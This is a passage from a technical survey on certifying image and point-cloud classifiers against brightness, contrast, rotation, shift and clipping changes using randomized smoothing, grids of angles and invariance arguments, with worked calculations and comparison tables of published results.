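Korzh and colleagues therefore estimate it. They draw many random parameters, compute the rate for each, sort the rates, and calculate the speed limit for every h from the running total. They repeat this on a grid of attack parameters and keep the largest values. The result does not depend on the network or the picture, so one calculation is enough for a whole test set. For brightness and contrast, this calculation took 170 seconds, and certifying 500 ImageNet pictures then took 1,350 seconds, compared with 1,675 seconds for Li and colleagues' method.

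*GSmooth* also bounds the slope of the vote. It trains a network to imitate a transformation. The network encodes the picture and the parameter separately, adds the two codes, and decodes the sum into an altered picture. Smoothing adds noise to the parameter and to the summed code. The certified radius shrinks as the imitation error and the part of the transformation that fails to compose grow. For changes that do compose, such as brightness with contrast, a simpler version of the theorem suffices. For this pair, *GSmooth* reports results of 82.5% on CIFAR-10 and 42.3% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the 82.4% and 41.4% for Li and colleagues' method.

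### Results on ImageNet

Korzh and colleagues compared the three methods on 500 ImageNet pictures. A dash means that they list no result.

| Change | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | factor 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.68 | – | 0.67 |
| Brightness and contrast | ±0.4, 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Brightness and translation | ±0.2, ±56 pixels | 0.46 | 0.02 | – |
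| Contrast and translation | 0.8 to 1.2, ±25 pixels | 0.09 | – | – |
| All three | ±0.2, 0.8 to 1.2, ±15 pixels | 0.06 | – | – |

The first three rows give little reason to prefer one method over another. With 500 pictures, a certified accuracy of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the lead of 0.03 for the combined change is small. Muravev and Petiushko's multiplicative method scored 0.68 on contrast, the same as General Lipschitz.

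Contrast combined with translation (moving the picture sideways or up and down) works badly, even though the ranges are narrower. Korzh and colleagues explain that the classifier is "over smoothed", meaning that the correct label often gets less than half of the vote. The arithmetic supports this explanation. Log-contrast and translation are both additive, so with the paper's noise settings the Gaussian formula requires a pA of only about 0.90 at the far corner of the range, which the base network apparently can't reach.

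I doubt that the combination itself is hopeless. Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet pictures against blur, translation, brightness and contrast at once, with blur parameters up to 10, shifts up to 10 pixels, and 20% changes in brightness and contrast. Korzh and colleagues report 20% for the same four changes over much smaller ranges. The two groups used similar contrast noise, and Li and colleagues used somewhat narrower translation noise. Differences in how the groups trained their networks seem a likely cause of the gap.

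### Is an estimated bound a proof?

The theorem behind General Lipschitz holds for the true functions ξ and ĝ, but the procedure uses estimates of them. The Clopper-Pearson bound accounts for the error in the sampled vote, but the published procedure includes no comparable safety margin for errors in the estimates of ξ and ĝ.

Korzh and colleagues argue that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws. They cite a standard inequality by which about 38,000 draws are enough to estimate a cumulative distribution to within 0.01, with a failure probability of 0.001. Estimating it to within 0.001 takes 3.8 million draws. They add that this inequality gives no guarantee for the inverse of the distribution, which the method also needs. The grid is another source of error, because the true maximum may lie between grid points. In their tests, a coarser grid made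 ĝ larger, which is the safe direction, but it also made ξ larger. The certificate uses the difference between two values of ξ, which they found to be stable.

The row for brightness and translation gives a concrete reason for caution. Both changes are additive, and with Gaussian noise the region that Li and colleagues certify for such changes is already the largest that anyone can prove from pA, so a better bound cannot explain the difference between 0.46 and 0.02. A shift of 56 pixels both horizontally and vertically also moves the picture 79 pixels, which is 2.6 standard deviations of the translation noise. With the 1,000 copies that Korzh and colleagues used, the sampling limit is below 2.5 standard deviations. So either their range leaves out the far diagonal shifts, or the numerical bound certifies some that it should not.

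I would treat these certificates as good numerical evidence, but not yet as guarantees at the 99.9% level. The missing step looks manageable for two or three parameters. For example, Khilji and colleagues check one of their two-dimensional examples with interval arithmetic, which rounds every intermediate result outwards so that the computed range contains the true value.

### Normalizing the picture instead

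For this pair of changes there is an alternative to smoothing that takes two lines of algebra. Let m be the mean of all pixel values in the picture and s their standard deviation. After the change, the mean is e^k · (m + b) and the standard deviation is e^k · s. Hence

( e^k · (x + b) − e^k · (m + b) ) / ( e^k · s ) = (x − m)/s.

Subtracting a picture's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes both k and b. A classifier that does this first receives the same input after every brightness and contrast change, so its certificate is constant by the argument for invariant classifiers. The mean and standard deviation must come from the picture itself. Many networks start with a normalization layer that uses fixed averages over the training set, which removes neither k nor b.

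The same holds for the loudness of a recording. Turning up the volume multiplies the whole waveform by one factor, and dividing by the waveform's standard deviation cancels that factor. A speech classifier that does this is unaffected by any volume change, whereas smoothing with Gaussian noise on the decibel scale certifies only a limited range.

Li and colleagues' ordinary network reached 74.4% on unaltered ImageNet pictures. If a network trained on normalized pictures came close to that, its accuracy would be well above the 59% to 62% in the table. It would also hold for changes of any size and require no random copies.

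Normalization also helps with the combinations that failed. Li and colleagues point out that a brightness and contrast change can be applied before or after a translation or blur with the same result. Suppose we smooth over translation only and normalize each copy before classifying it. We can then treat the attacker's brightness and contrast change as if it came after the translations, where normalization cancels it. The certificate for all three changes together is therefore the certificate for translation alone. Korzh and colleagues report 0.49 for translation alone, up to 56 pixels, against 0.06 for the three together, up to 15 pixels. A normalized network would need its own test, but there is a lot of room for improvement.

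The classifier can no longer use m or s, two numbers out of the 150,528 in an ImageNet picture. They hardly matter for recognizing a car, but they matter more when the answer depends on the absolute level, as in telling dusk from noon on the same street or judging tissue density from a scan. In a recording, the classifier can no longer use volume to tell a distant siren from a near one. A completely flat picture has s = 0 and needs a separate rule.

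Dividing by s also magnifies any other disturbance in a low-contrast picture. A pixel change of L2 length 1 grows to length 20 when s = 0.05, compared with 4 when s = 0.25. A classifier that is perfectly safe against contrast changes may therefore be easier to fool with a little added noise.

### What clipping does to both methods

All of this assumes that pixel values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but ordinary image files clip them to that range. For example, if an attacker adds 0.1 to four pixels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and then multiplies by 1.25, the results are 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 and 1.125, and the last one clips to 1.

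| Original pixel | Normalized, no clipping | Normalized, with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.43 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

Clipping altered only one pixel, but all four normalized values changed because the mean and standard deviation depend on that pixel. With a larger shift, the two brightest pixels would both equal 1, and no later step could recover the difference between them.

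If a received picture has no pixels at exactly 0 or 1, the receiver can rule out clipping, because clipped pixels always take one of those values. The picture's normalized version then equals the original's, up to rounding. Rounding causes serious error only when the change is extreme. For example, a contrast factor of 0.01 leaves at most four of the 256 brightness levels.

Clipping also breaks smoothing certificates. If the attacker adds 0.4 to a pixel of 0.8, it clips at 1, and a random shift of −0.4 then takes it to 0.6 instead of back to 0.8. The composition rule fails, so the certificate no longer holds. Li and colleagues state that they certify brightness and contrast changes without clipping. On MNIST they report 97.6% against at most 74% for an earlier method, Semantify-NN, but the comparison is uneven because Semantify-NN does include clipping.

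The double smoothing that handled 8-bit rounding for gamma correction would not help much here. If clipping changes a tenth of the values in an ImageNet image by 0.2 each, the image moves about 25 in L2 distance, while pixel-noise certificates on ImageNet reach about 3.

Clipping between the attack and the noise undermines the proof. If the system instead clips each random copy just before passing it to the network, the proof still holds, because that step is the same for the original and the attacked picture and counts as part of the base classifier.

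### Discarding the saturated copies

Strong random shifts produce copies that are almost entirely white or black. The network cannot classify these copies reliably, which lowers pA. An apparent fix is to discard them and take the vote among the rest.

Khilji and colleagues showed in September 2026 that this can produce false certificates, because the theorem applies to shares of all copies, while a vote among the kept copies uses those shares divided by the probability of keeping a copy. That probability changes when the attacker moves the input.

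The example quoted there has a single parameter u, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The model favours label 0 for negative u and label 1 for positive u, and its confidence exceeds 90% only below −1 or above 1. The system keeps a copy only if the model is more than 90% confident. For an input at u = −0.1, 18.4% of the copies fall below −1 and count for label 0, while 13.6% fall above 1 and count for label 1. Label 0 has 57.6% of the vote among the kept copies, so the usual formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19. By symmetry, however, the label changes at u = 0, only 0.10 away.

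With the discarded copies back in the denominator, the Gaussian formula with both labels gives the true distance:

½ · ( Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136) ) = ½ · ( −0.9 + 1.1 ) = 0.10.

Neither label has half of all the copies, so the shortcut pB = 1 − pA would be useless here. The repaired procedure therefore has to bound the runner-up separately. It computes two bounds from the same sample and takes the smaller one. This doesn't change the classifier's predictions or require extra runs of the network.

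A stricter filter makes the error worse. If the system in this example kept only copies below −4 or above 4, an input at −0.26 would get 90% of the kept votes. The usual formula would give a certified radius of 1.28, about five times the true distance. Khilji and colleagues prove that, for filters in general, the vote among kept copies alone cannot guarantee any positive radius.

The paper proves that the usual formula stays valid under Gaussian noise when the set a filter keeps is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. A filter that discards copies with too many saturated pixels meets this condition when only brightness changes. More pixels saturate as the shift grows in either direction, so the filter keeps a single interval of shifts, which is convex.

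The argument fails when contrast is added. Suppose a picture has values from 0.2 to 0.8 and we keep only copies in which no pixel saturates. The changes (k, b) = (−1, 1.9) and (0.4, −0.15) both pass, but their midpoint, (−0.3, 0.875), takes the brightest pixel to 1.24, above the maximum of 1. The set of kept changes is therefore not convex. The attacker's contrast change also alters the width of the brightness noise, which the result for convex sets does not cover. Clipping the copies and counting them all avoids both problems.

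Filtering may not help. Khilji and colleagues tested a published image classifier that smooths with pixel noise and discards noisy copies on which the model is less than 90% confident. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the vote among the kept copies appeared to certify 60% of the pictures. The corrected calculation certified 32%, while the same network without the filter certified 39%. In a set of 128 pictures chosen in advance, they confirmed 12 cases in which the label changed inside the radius given by the uncorrected formula.

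## Rotating and shifting images: transformations that return to the start

Unlike brightening or blurring, a full 360-degree rotation returns an image to where it started. A sideways shift eventually does too, if the pixels that leave on the right come back in on the left. The angle or shift can therefore be drawn uniformly from all possible values, and this noise certifies every rotation or shift at once. Noise that is only roughly uniform can do the same when the winning class leads the vote over noisy copies by a large enough margin.

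The calculations start with ideal rotation, where rotating an image by 20 degrees and then by 30 gives exactly the same result as rotating it by 50. On a pixel grid this is only approximately true, and most of the work on certifying real photographs deals with the approximation error.

### From an arc to the whole circle

Let the random angle be uniform on an arc that extends λ degrees to either side of zero. If the arc is short, this is the uniform interval again, and the certificate covers every rotation smaller than

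λ · (2pA − 1).

With pA = 0.9, the certified angle is 0.8λ, where λ is the half-width of the arc. Widening the arc increases the certified angle proportionally, as long as pA stays the same.

Once the arc covers most of the circle, the part it leaves out starts to matter. Call this gap G = 360 − 2λ. The attack turns the gap together with the arc, and label A can lose only the old angles that now lie in the gap. These span at most G degrees, however far the attacker turns the picture. The loss therefore never exceeds G/(2λ), and the label is safe at every angle if

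pA > 1/2 + G/(2λ).

At pA = 0.9, this happens once the half-width exceeds about 129 degrees, and the certified angle then jumps from 103 degrees to the whole circle.

| Half-width of the arc | Interval formula, pA = 0.9 | Certificate on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 24° | 24° |
| 90° | 72° | 72° |
| 120° | 96° | 96° |
| 135° | 108° | every angle |
| 180° | 144° | every angle |

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021) smooth over rotations this way in *DeformRS*. They trained networks with ten half-widths from 18 to 180 degrees and certified them all with the interval formula, written with pB in place of 1 − pA. In their setting, the attacker's angle and the random angle add up before the rotated picture is drawn, so the ideal calculation applies exactly. Their formula is valid, but for the widest arcs it certifies a smaller range of rotations than it could. At 180 degrees the noise is uniform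 on the circle, so any lead certifies every rotation.

### Nearly uniform noise and its floor

The gap argument is a special case of a more general one. Suppose that no rotation changes the smoothing distribution by more than t in total variation distance. Let S be the set of angles at which the base classifier gives label A. Before the attack, S has probability pA. The attack changes the probability of any set by at most t, so S keeps at least pA − t. Every image with

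pA > 0.5 + t

therefore keeps its label at all angles.

Nothing in this proof is specific to circles, but on the real line t is always 1, so no vote can meet the condition.

For a smooth example, take the density

(1 + e · cos θ) / (2π),

with θ in radians and e between 0 and 1. It favours angles near upright and becomes uniform when e = 0. A rotation by d changes this density at θ by

(e/π) · sin(d/2) · |sin(θ − d/2)|.

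The total variation distance is half the integral of this change around the circle. The integral of |sin| over a full turn is 4, so the distance is

(2e/π) · sin(d/2).

It is largest for a half turn, where it equals 2e/π. For e = 0.2 that is 0.127, so a vote above 0.627 certifies every angle. A vote of pA = 0.55 certifies rotations up to 46 degrees, and pA = 0.6 certifies rotations up to 104 degrees.

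The condition is slightly stricter than it needs to be, because the set of angles that loses the most votes may not have probability pA to begin with. The exact calculation goes back to the worst base classifier. For a half turn, it gives label A to an arc centred on upright, and the threshold is the old probability of the arc whose new probability is one half. (Half turns are the worst case for this density, so the threshold covers all other angles too.)

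| e | Largest distance t | Threshold 0.5 + t | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.564 | 0.563 |
| 0.2 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.818 | 0.787 |
| 1 | 0.637 | none | 0.971 |

The two thresholds are nearly equal when the noise is close to uniform. At e = 1 the simple condition fails completely, but a vote above 0.971 still certifies every angle.

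Certified accuracy starts at the share of images with a correct majority, falls as sin(d/2) grows, and reaches its minimum at 180 degrees, where it equals the share of images whose correct label gets more than 0.5 + t of the vote. Suppose the correct label's share of the vote is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across a test set. With e = 0.2, the simple condition then certifies 90% of images at 45 degrees, 82% at 90 degrees and 75% at 180 degrees. With e = 0.1 the minimum is 87%, and as e goes to 0 certified accuracy becomes the same at every angle.

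Noise that favours upright pictures adds little accuracy. Compared with uniform noise, it changes a label's share of the vote by at most e/π, or 0.064 when e = 0.2. For the network that recognizes a cup only within 40 degrees of upright, the vote for "cup" rises from 22% to 26%, and the smoothed classifier still gets the cup wrong.

### The cost for 6 and 9

The small gain matters for inputs whose labels tie exactly under uniform noise. For example, the base classifier discussed earlier labels a tilted 6 as "6" until the image is closer to an upright 9. Under the density above, angles within 90 degrees of upright have probability 0.5 + e/π. With e = 0.2, the correct label for each digit gets 0.564 of the vote, so the smoothed classifier gets both right.

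This vote is necessarily below 0.627, because no method can certify both digits at every angle. The condition holds while (2e/π) · sin(d/2) is less than e/π, which is true up to 60 degrees for any value of e. The label changes at 90 degrees. If the network labels the other eight digits correctly at every angle, the ideal curve is at 100% up to 60 degrees and at 80% after that.

Sampling makes the 60 degrees hard to reach. At an error rate of 0.001 and with e = 0.2, a typical run with 1,000 copies certifies a 6 for only about 14 degrees, and one with 100,000 copies certifies it for about 55. Making e ten times smaller lowers the threshold for the other digits, but it also makes the 6's lead ten times smaller, so establishing that "6" has a majority takes about 59,000 copies instead of 590.

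An arc with a half-width of 90 degrees suits these two digits better. The random versions of a 6 and a 9 then coincide only at the ends of the arc, where the digit lies on its side. With this arc, Alfarra and colleagues report an average certified rotation of 85 degrees on MNIST. The interval formula cannot give more than 90, so their network must have labelled nearly all digits correctly at nearly all angles in the half circle. But a half circle leaves a gap of 180 degrees, so this noise can never certify every angle.

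### Shifts that wrap around

Cyclic shifts, in which pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, form a finite group. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 · 32 = 1,024 of them, counting the shift by zero. As with the four quarter turns, the network can label every version, so the uniform vote is an exact count with no sampling error. Any fixed order among the labels can break ties. A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 cyclic shifts, about half as many as the random copies researchers often draw to certify a picture.

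When an ordinary camera moves, part of the scene leaves the frame instead of wrapping around to the other side, and software has to fill the strip that opens there with made-up pixels. The table shows a row of four pixels that shifts one step right and then one step back.

| Rule at the border | Original | After the shift | After shifting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap around | 1 2 3 4 | 4 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 4 |
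| Fill with black | 1 2 3 4 | 0 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 0 |
| Reflect at the edge | 1 2 3 4 | 2 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 2 |

Only the wrap-around rule restores the row. Under the other two rules the pixel with value 4 is lost, so shifts do not form a group and the uniform vote loses its guarantee. The exception is a picture with a plain black margin, such as a handwritten digit, as long as the combined shifts stay within the margin.

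Li and colleagues treat reflected shifts as additive and black-padded ones as not additive. The small example suggests that reflected shifts aren't additive either, though this is less visible. Strictly, Li and colleagues' certificates for shifts apply when the attacker's shift is added to the random shift before the software moves the image, as in the setting of Alfarra and colleagues.

Under that reading, they certified 50.0% of ImageNet pictures for shifts of up to 100 pixels, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 pixels. A standard deviation of 40 gave 55.4%. A standard deviation of 20 gave 0.0%, because the sampling limit with 100,000 copies is only 76 pixels at that noise level.

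Because there are finitely many whole-pixel shifts within a given distance, one can also check them directly by running an ordinary network on each, whatever the border rule. About 31,400 shifts lie within 100 pixels. Li and colleagues list 43.2% on ImageNet for VeriVis, an earlier tool that enumerates transformations this way. Enumeration requires the network to be right on every shift, whereas smoothing requires only a sufficient majority.

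### What the pixel grid does to a rotation

After a rotation, most pixels of the new picture correspond to points between the pixels of the old one. Their values are usually computed by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. Averaging blurs the picture slightly, so rotating in two steps blurs it twice instead of once. Quarter turns of a square picture are an exception because they move every pixel exactly onto another.

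A rotation also moves the corners of the picture out of the frame. Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest central circle, and Fischer and colleagues use a similar mask. This removes about 21% of a square picture but prevents sudden jumps when corners enter or leave the frame.

The total variation argument doesn't hold under even a small interpolation error, because it compares probabilities of angles and assumes that equal total angles give equal pictures. If every picture in one cloud differs from every picture in the other by a faint blur, the two clouds may have no picture in common, and some base classifiers could label them differently. A proof therefore needs some guarantee that tiny pixel changes don't affect the base classifier's output.

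Fischer and colleagues get this from the double smoothing that Muravev and Petiushko later borrowed for 8-bit gamma correction. Here E bounds the difference between the picture rotated twice and the picture rotated once. The inner vote uses pixel noise, as before, and the outer vote uses random Gaussian angles. Their proposed defences find E in different ways and therefore give different guarantees.

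### Three kinds of guarantee

In BaseSPT, Fischer and colleagues leave out the inner vote and ignore the interpolation error, so the defence has no certificate. To test it, they tried 100 random rotations within 30 degrees on each picture and kept the one that was worst for an ordinary network. The network's accuracy on these rotated pictures was 26% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Smoothing the same network, without retraining, raised its accuracy to 85% and 76%. These figures may overstate how well the defence works, because the attack targeted the ordinary network and not the smoothed one.

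DistSPT gives a statistical guarantee for pictures from the same source as the data. Its bound, E, is chosen from training images. For MNIST, E = 0.45 holds at 99.9% or more of the random angles for at least 99% of images. A certificate for a new picture therefore relies on that picture not being in the remaining 1%.

A variant of DistSPT computes a separate, usually smaller E for each test image. The variant needs the unaltered image, so it can measure certified accuracy on a test set but cannot certify an image that may already have been rotated. The table gives certified accuracy for rotations up to 30 degrees. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes.

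| Data | Random angles | One E for all images | Separate E per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 200 | 85% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 19% | 22% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 50 | 50% | – |
| ImageNet | 50 | 6% | 11% |

For both ImageNet collections, finding the worst attack angle took too much computation, so the worst of ten random angles was used instead. Those certificates hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random. These figures are corrected, because the version published in 2020 had an implementation bug.

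The low accuracy is partly due to using too few random angles. With 50 angles, certifying 30 degrees allows at most one vote for another class. Using 200 angles raised the per-image ImageNet result from 11% to 16%.

The larger obstacle is the pixel noise. With E = 1.35 and noise of 0.55, a random angle counts for the label only if its inner vote is above 99.3%. The networks trained to withstand this noise classified 78% of Restricted ImageNet correctly but only 38% of full ImageNet. Images are the same size in both datasets, so Fischer and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is the base classifier, not the resolution.

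IndivSPT certifies a received image without access to the original, so it first works out which originals are possible. Every received pixel is an average of four original pixels, and the range of allowed angles limits where those four can lie. Solving for one original pixel gives an interval for its value, and intersecting the intervals from several received pixels narrows it. In a worked example with an angle between 23 and 26 degrees, one original pixel must have a value between 0.73 and 1. If the intervals for some pixel have no value in common, the true angle must lie outside the assumed range, and IndivSPT can discard that range.

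The error bound E then has to hold for all the remaining originals. On MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier was correct for 82%, and the method proved that the label matched the unseen original's for 81%. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, including fractions of a pixel, the classifier was correct for 75%, and the method proved the match for 59%. This is the strongest of the guarantees and would be desirable in a deployed system, but they report results for it only on MNIST.

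All these experiments use Gaussian angles, with standard deviations between 10 and 40 degrees. Uniform angles on the full circle would fit the same construction. If E holds for all attack angles and all but a small share ρ of the random ones, a lead of more than 2ρ would certify every rotation of a real picture. The inner classifier would then have to withstand pixel noise at most angles of the circle, which would be difficult for the ImageNet networks above.

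### A grid of angles in place of random ones

Li and colleagues dropped the random angles altogether. Their method for rotation places a fixed grid of angles over the range to be certified and treats any angle in between as a small pixel change to the nearest grid picture. For one image it goes as follows:

1. Rotate the image by each of N evenly spaced angles.
2. For each rotated image, take a vote over copies with Gaussian pixel noise and compute the usual L2 radius.
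3. Compute an upper bound M on the L2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the closest grid image.
4. Certify the whole range if every grid image gets the same label and the smallest radius is larger than M.

For example, if every grid image has a vote of 0.9 and the pixel noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, each radius is 0.64. The grid must then be fine enough that every image in between is within 0.64 of a grid image.

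Because the bound M must cover a continuum of angles, they place a second, finer set of angles inside each gap of the grid, measure the squared distance at these angles, and add an allowance for how much it could grow between them. The allowance accounts for pixels far from the centre, which move faster, and for neighbouring pixels with very different colours, which change more. The network never has to label the finer angles, so using them takes little computation. On CIFAR-10, with 556 grid angles and 200 finer ones in each gap, computing M took less than two seconds.

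Voting takes most of the time because it uses up to 10,000 noisy copies per grid angle. The procedure stops sampling an angle as soon as its radius is clearly above M, and stops testing the picture at the first angle that fails. Testing hundreds of angles does not multiply the risk of a false certificate, because every angle must pass. If one angle should fail, a false certificate can occur only if the test for that angle is wrong.

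With this method they certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures for all rotations within 30 degrees, which in 2021 was the first substantial guarantee against arbitrary rotation attacks on that dataset. For scaling, which has the same interpolation problem, they certified 26.4% for size changes of up to 30%. Rotation results were much better on smaller pictures, with 97.4% certified on MNIST within 50 degrees and 63.6% on CIFAR-10 within 30 degrees. Adding brightness changes of up to 20% to the ImageNet rotations lowered the certified share from 30.4% to 26.8%.

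The guarantee costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, as their ImageNet results for three noise levels show.

| Pixel noise | Rotation, no attack | Rotation, certified within 30° | Scaling, no attack | Scaling, certified within 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% | 33.8% | 17.4% |

An ordinary network gets 74.4% accuracy without attack. Under the strongest rotation attacks tested, it still got 37.0%, close to the smoothed classifier's 37.8%, and under scaling attacks it got 49.8% against the smoothed classifier's 36.4%. For these two transformations on ImageNet, smoothing therefore adds a proof but hardly any measured robustness. A finer grid would take more computation, but it would reduce M and so allow weaker pixel noise, which might recover some accuracy.

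### Where the angle distribution went

The method randomizes only the pixels, using Gaussian noise, so it has no smoothing distribution over angles to choose. The table above compares three widths of the Gaussian. The angles come from a fixed grid, and the method requires each one to pass its own test instead of combining the results in a vote. Arcs, densities that favour upright pictures, and the threshold 0.5 + t therefore have no counterpart here.

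Uniform noise on the circle also requires less of the base classifier than a grid over the full circle. It certifies a picture at every angle as long as the correct label wins the vote, even if the network fails on a third of the angles, whereas the grid would require the network to succeed at every angle tested. But a grid can handle 6 and 9, because it only needs to cover the range of angles being certified.

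*GSmooth* uses both random transformation parameters and added noise inside its imitation network. An experiment on rotational blur, the streaks from a spinning camera, suggests that the level of added noise matters more. On CIFAR-10, with the added noise fixed at 0.10, certified accuracy stayed between 45.5% and 48.4% while the parameter noise rose from 0.1 to 0.75. Raising the added noise from 0.10 to 0.25 cut accuracy from 48.4% to 18.3%. For rotation itself, *GSmooth* certified somewhat less than the grid did, which the paper attributes to Li and colleagues' more careful error bound.

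### Recent results without smoothing

Some more recent methods certify robustness to rotation without randomness. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, a faster version of the earlier tool DeepG. They want to verify networks that detect runways for landing aircraft, and they do not use randomized smoothing because its guarantees hold only with high probability.

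The method bounds each pixel's value as the angle changes. It fits one straight line below the values at a few sampled angles and another above them, then moves both lines outwards to cover any value the pixel could take between the samples. The lines enclose every rotated picture, and a verification program checks that the network gives the same label to everything they enclose. Cutting the range of angles into smaller pieces makes the lines fit more closely. For MNIST digits rotated within 30 degrees, the method certified 86% with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces, which is every digit that the network classified correctly.

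Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds for each of these digits, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. It also certified 18% of the small photographs tested from TinyImageNet against rotations within 5 degrees, using a network with no special training for rotation. Each test used 100 images, so the percentages are rough.

The table collects results for rotations within 10 degrees on CIFAR-10.

| Source | Certified accuracy | How the method handles angles |
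|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues, separate E per image | 37% | Gaussian angles and pixel noise |
| Li and colleagues | 70.6% | fixed grid and pixel noise |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 91.8% | uniform angles |
| *GSmooth* | 65.6% | random angles and added noise |
| Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues | 65% | lines around each pixel's values |

The networks and test images differ, so small gaps mean little. The 91.8% stands out because it applies to a weaker attacker, who controls only the angle, as in a simulator that renders the scene, and never submits an already interpolated image. Such a system needs no pixel noise, so its network can stay more accurate. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rotates an existing photograph.

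Some deterministic methods handle more than rotation in the picture plane. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of camera viewpoint, which also tilt and stretch a flat scene. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers networks that steer a system using camera images, and allows several objects in one image to change in different ways at once.

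## Point clouds: using a model's invariance to certify other perturbations

A point cloud describes a shape as a list of points in space. Laser scanners on cars produce point clouds, and software can make them by sampling points from the surface of a 3D design. The scanner's position, its orientation and the order of the points don't affect the shape, so many point-cloud classifiers are built to give the same output when some or all of these change.

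Subtracting the average point from every point makes a classifier invariant to position. PointNet, a standard network for point clouds, is invariant to the order of the points because it processes each one in the same way and keeps only the largest value of each resulting feature. For orientation, principal component analysis finds the directions in which the cloud spreads most, and these can be aligned with the coordinate axes. Each direction can point either way, which leaves eight possible poses in three dimensions. If the cloud spreads almost equally in several directions, their order is also unclear, and there are 48 poses. A network that averages its outputs over all these poses is invariant to rotation. It is also invariant to reflection, because half of the poses are mirror images. This could be a drawback for molecules, whose mirror images can behave differently.

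For such a network, a certificate against shifts, rotations or reordering is constant and trivial. Schuchardt and Günnemann ask whether the invariance also helps certify robustness against an attacker who can move every point separately.

### From a ball to everything that can reach it

Let X be a cloud of N points, stored as a table with one row per point, and let the attacker change it to X + Δ. Smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The usual certificate then covers every Δ whose L2 length ‖Δ‖ is below r = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

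Now suppose that the smoothed classifier g is invariant under a group, and that some transformation t in the group moves an attacked cloud X′ into this ball. Then

g(X′) = g(t·X′) = g(X).

The first equality holds by invariance and the second by the ordinary certificate, so the label of X′ is safe too. Schuchardt and Günnemann call this an orbit-based certificate, because it covers the ball together with the orbits of all the clouds in it. To check a particular cloud, we align it with the original as closely as the group allows and test whether the remaining distance is below r. The alignment method depends on the group:

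- For translation, subtract the average row of Δ from every row.
- For rotation, a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives the best angle directly.
- For reordering, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching between the two lists of points.
- For all three at once, nobody knows an efficient exact method, but an approximate alignment is enough if it brings the cloud within r. A poor alignment can miss a safe cloud but cannot certify an unsafe one.

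For translation, the attack splits into a common shift, which is the average row Δ̄, and whatever remains:

‖Δ‖² = N · ‖Δ̄‖² + ‖Δ − Δ̄‖².

For 1,000 points in three dimensions, with σ = 0.1 and pA = 0.99, the certified radius r is 0.233. If an attacker moves every point 0.1 to the right, ‖Δ‖ is 0.1 · √1000 = 3.16, more than 13 times r. A certificate that doesn't use invariance covers a common shift of at most 0.007. If the model is translation-invariant, subtracting the average displacement from Δ leaves zero, so the certificate covers a common shift of any size.

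Suppose the attacker also adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.004 to every coordinate. The total length is then 3.17, but after centring only about 0.004 · √3000 = 0.219 remains, which is still below 0.233. With errors of 0.005, the remainder is 0.274 and the certificate fails, whether or not there is a common shift.

Schuchardt and Günnemann point out that the new certified region has infinitely more volume than the ball. In most directions, though, it extends barely further than the ball does. Common shifts make up only 3 of the 3,000 dimensions in the example, so centring shortens a random perturbation by about 0.05%. It shortens the perturbation by the same proportion when an attacker moves a single point. The invariance removes the part of an attack that resembles a shift or rotation but barely changes the classifier's protection against the rest.

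### The worst invariant classifier

The worst-case classifier among all those with the observed pA determines the certified ball, and that classifier need not be invariant. Considering only invariant classifiers might give a stronger guarantee.

To carry out this search, Schuchardt and Günnemann choose one cloud from every orbit as its canonical representative. This can be the cloud whose first point lies at the origin for translation, or on the positive horizontal axis for rotation in the plane. For rotation in three dimensions, the second point must also lie in a fixed half-plane, because the cloud can still turn around the line through the origin and its first point.

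Invariant classifiers correspond exactly to labellings of the representatives, so replacing each noisy cloud by its representative removes the invariance constraint. Applying the Neyman-Pearson lemma to the distributions of the representatives before and after the attack then gives the worst invariant classifier. The resulting certificate is tight, meaning that no stronger certificate follows from pA and the invariance alone.

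For translation, the tight certificate guarantees label A a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖Δ − Δ̄‖/σ ),

which exceeds one half under exactly the same condition as before. We can see why from the flat boundary of the ordinary worst-case classifier. After centring, this boundary is at right angles to Δ − Δ̄, whose rows add up to zero. Moving the whole cloud therefore slides it parallel to the boundary and never across it. The worst classifier was translation-invariant already, so restricting the search to invariant classifiers doesn't exclude it.

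Turning a cloud, on the other hand, can carry it across a flat boundary. The restriction then excludes the ordinary worst case, and Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that the tight certificate for rotation is strictly stronger than the orbit-based one. (The exceptions are a pA of exactly 0 or 1 and an attacked cloud that is only a rotated copy of the original.)

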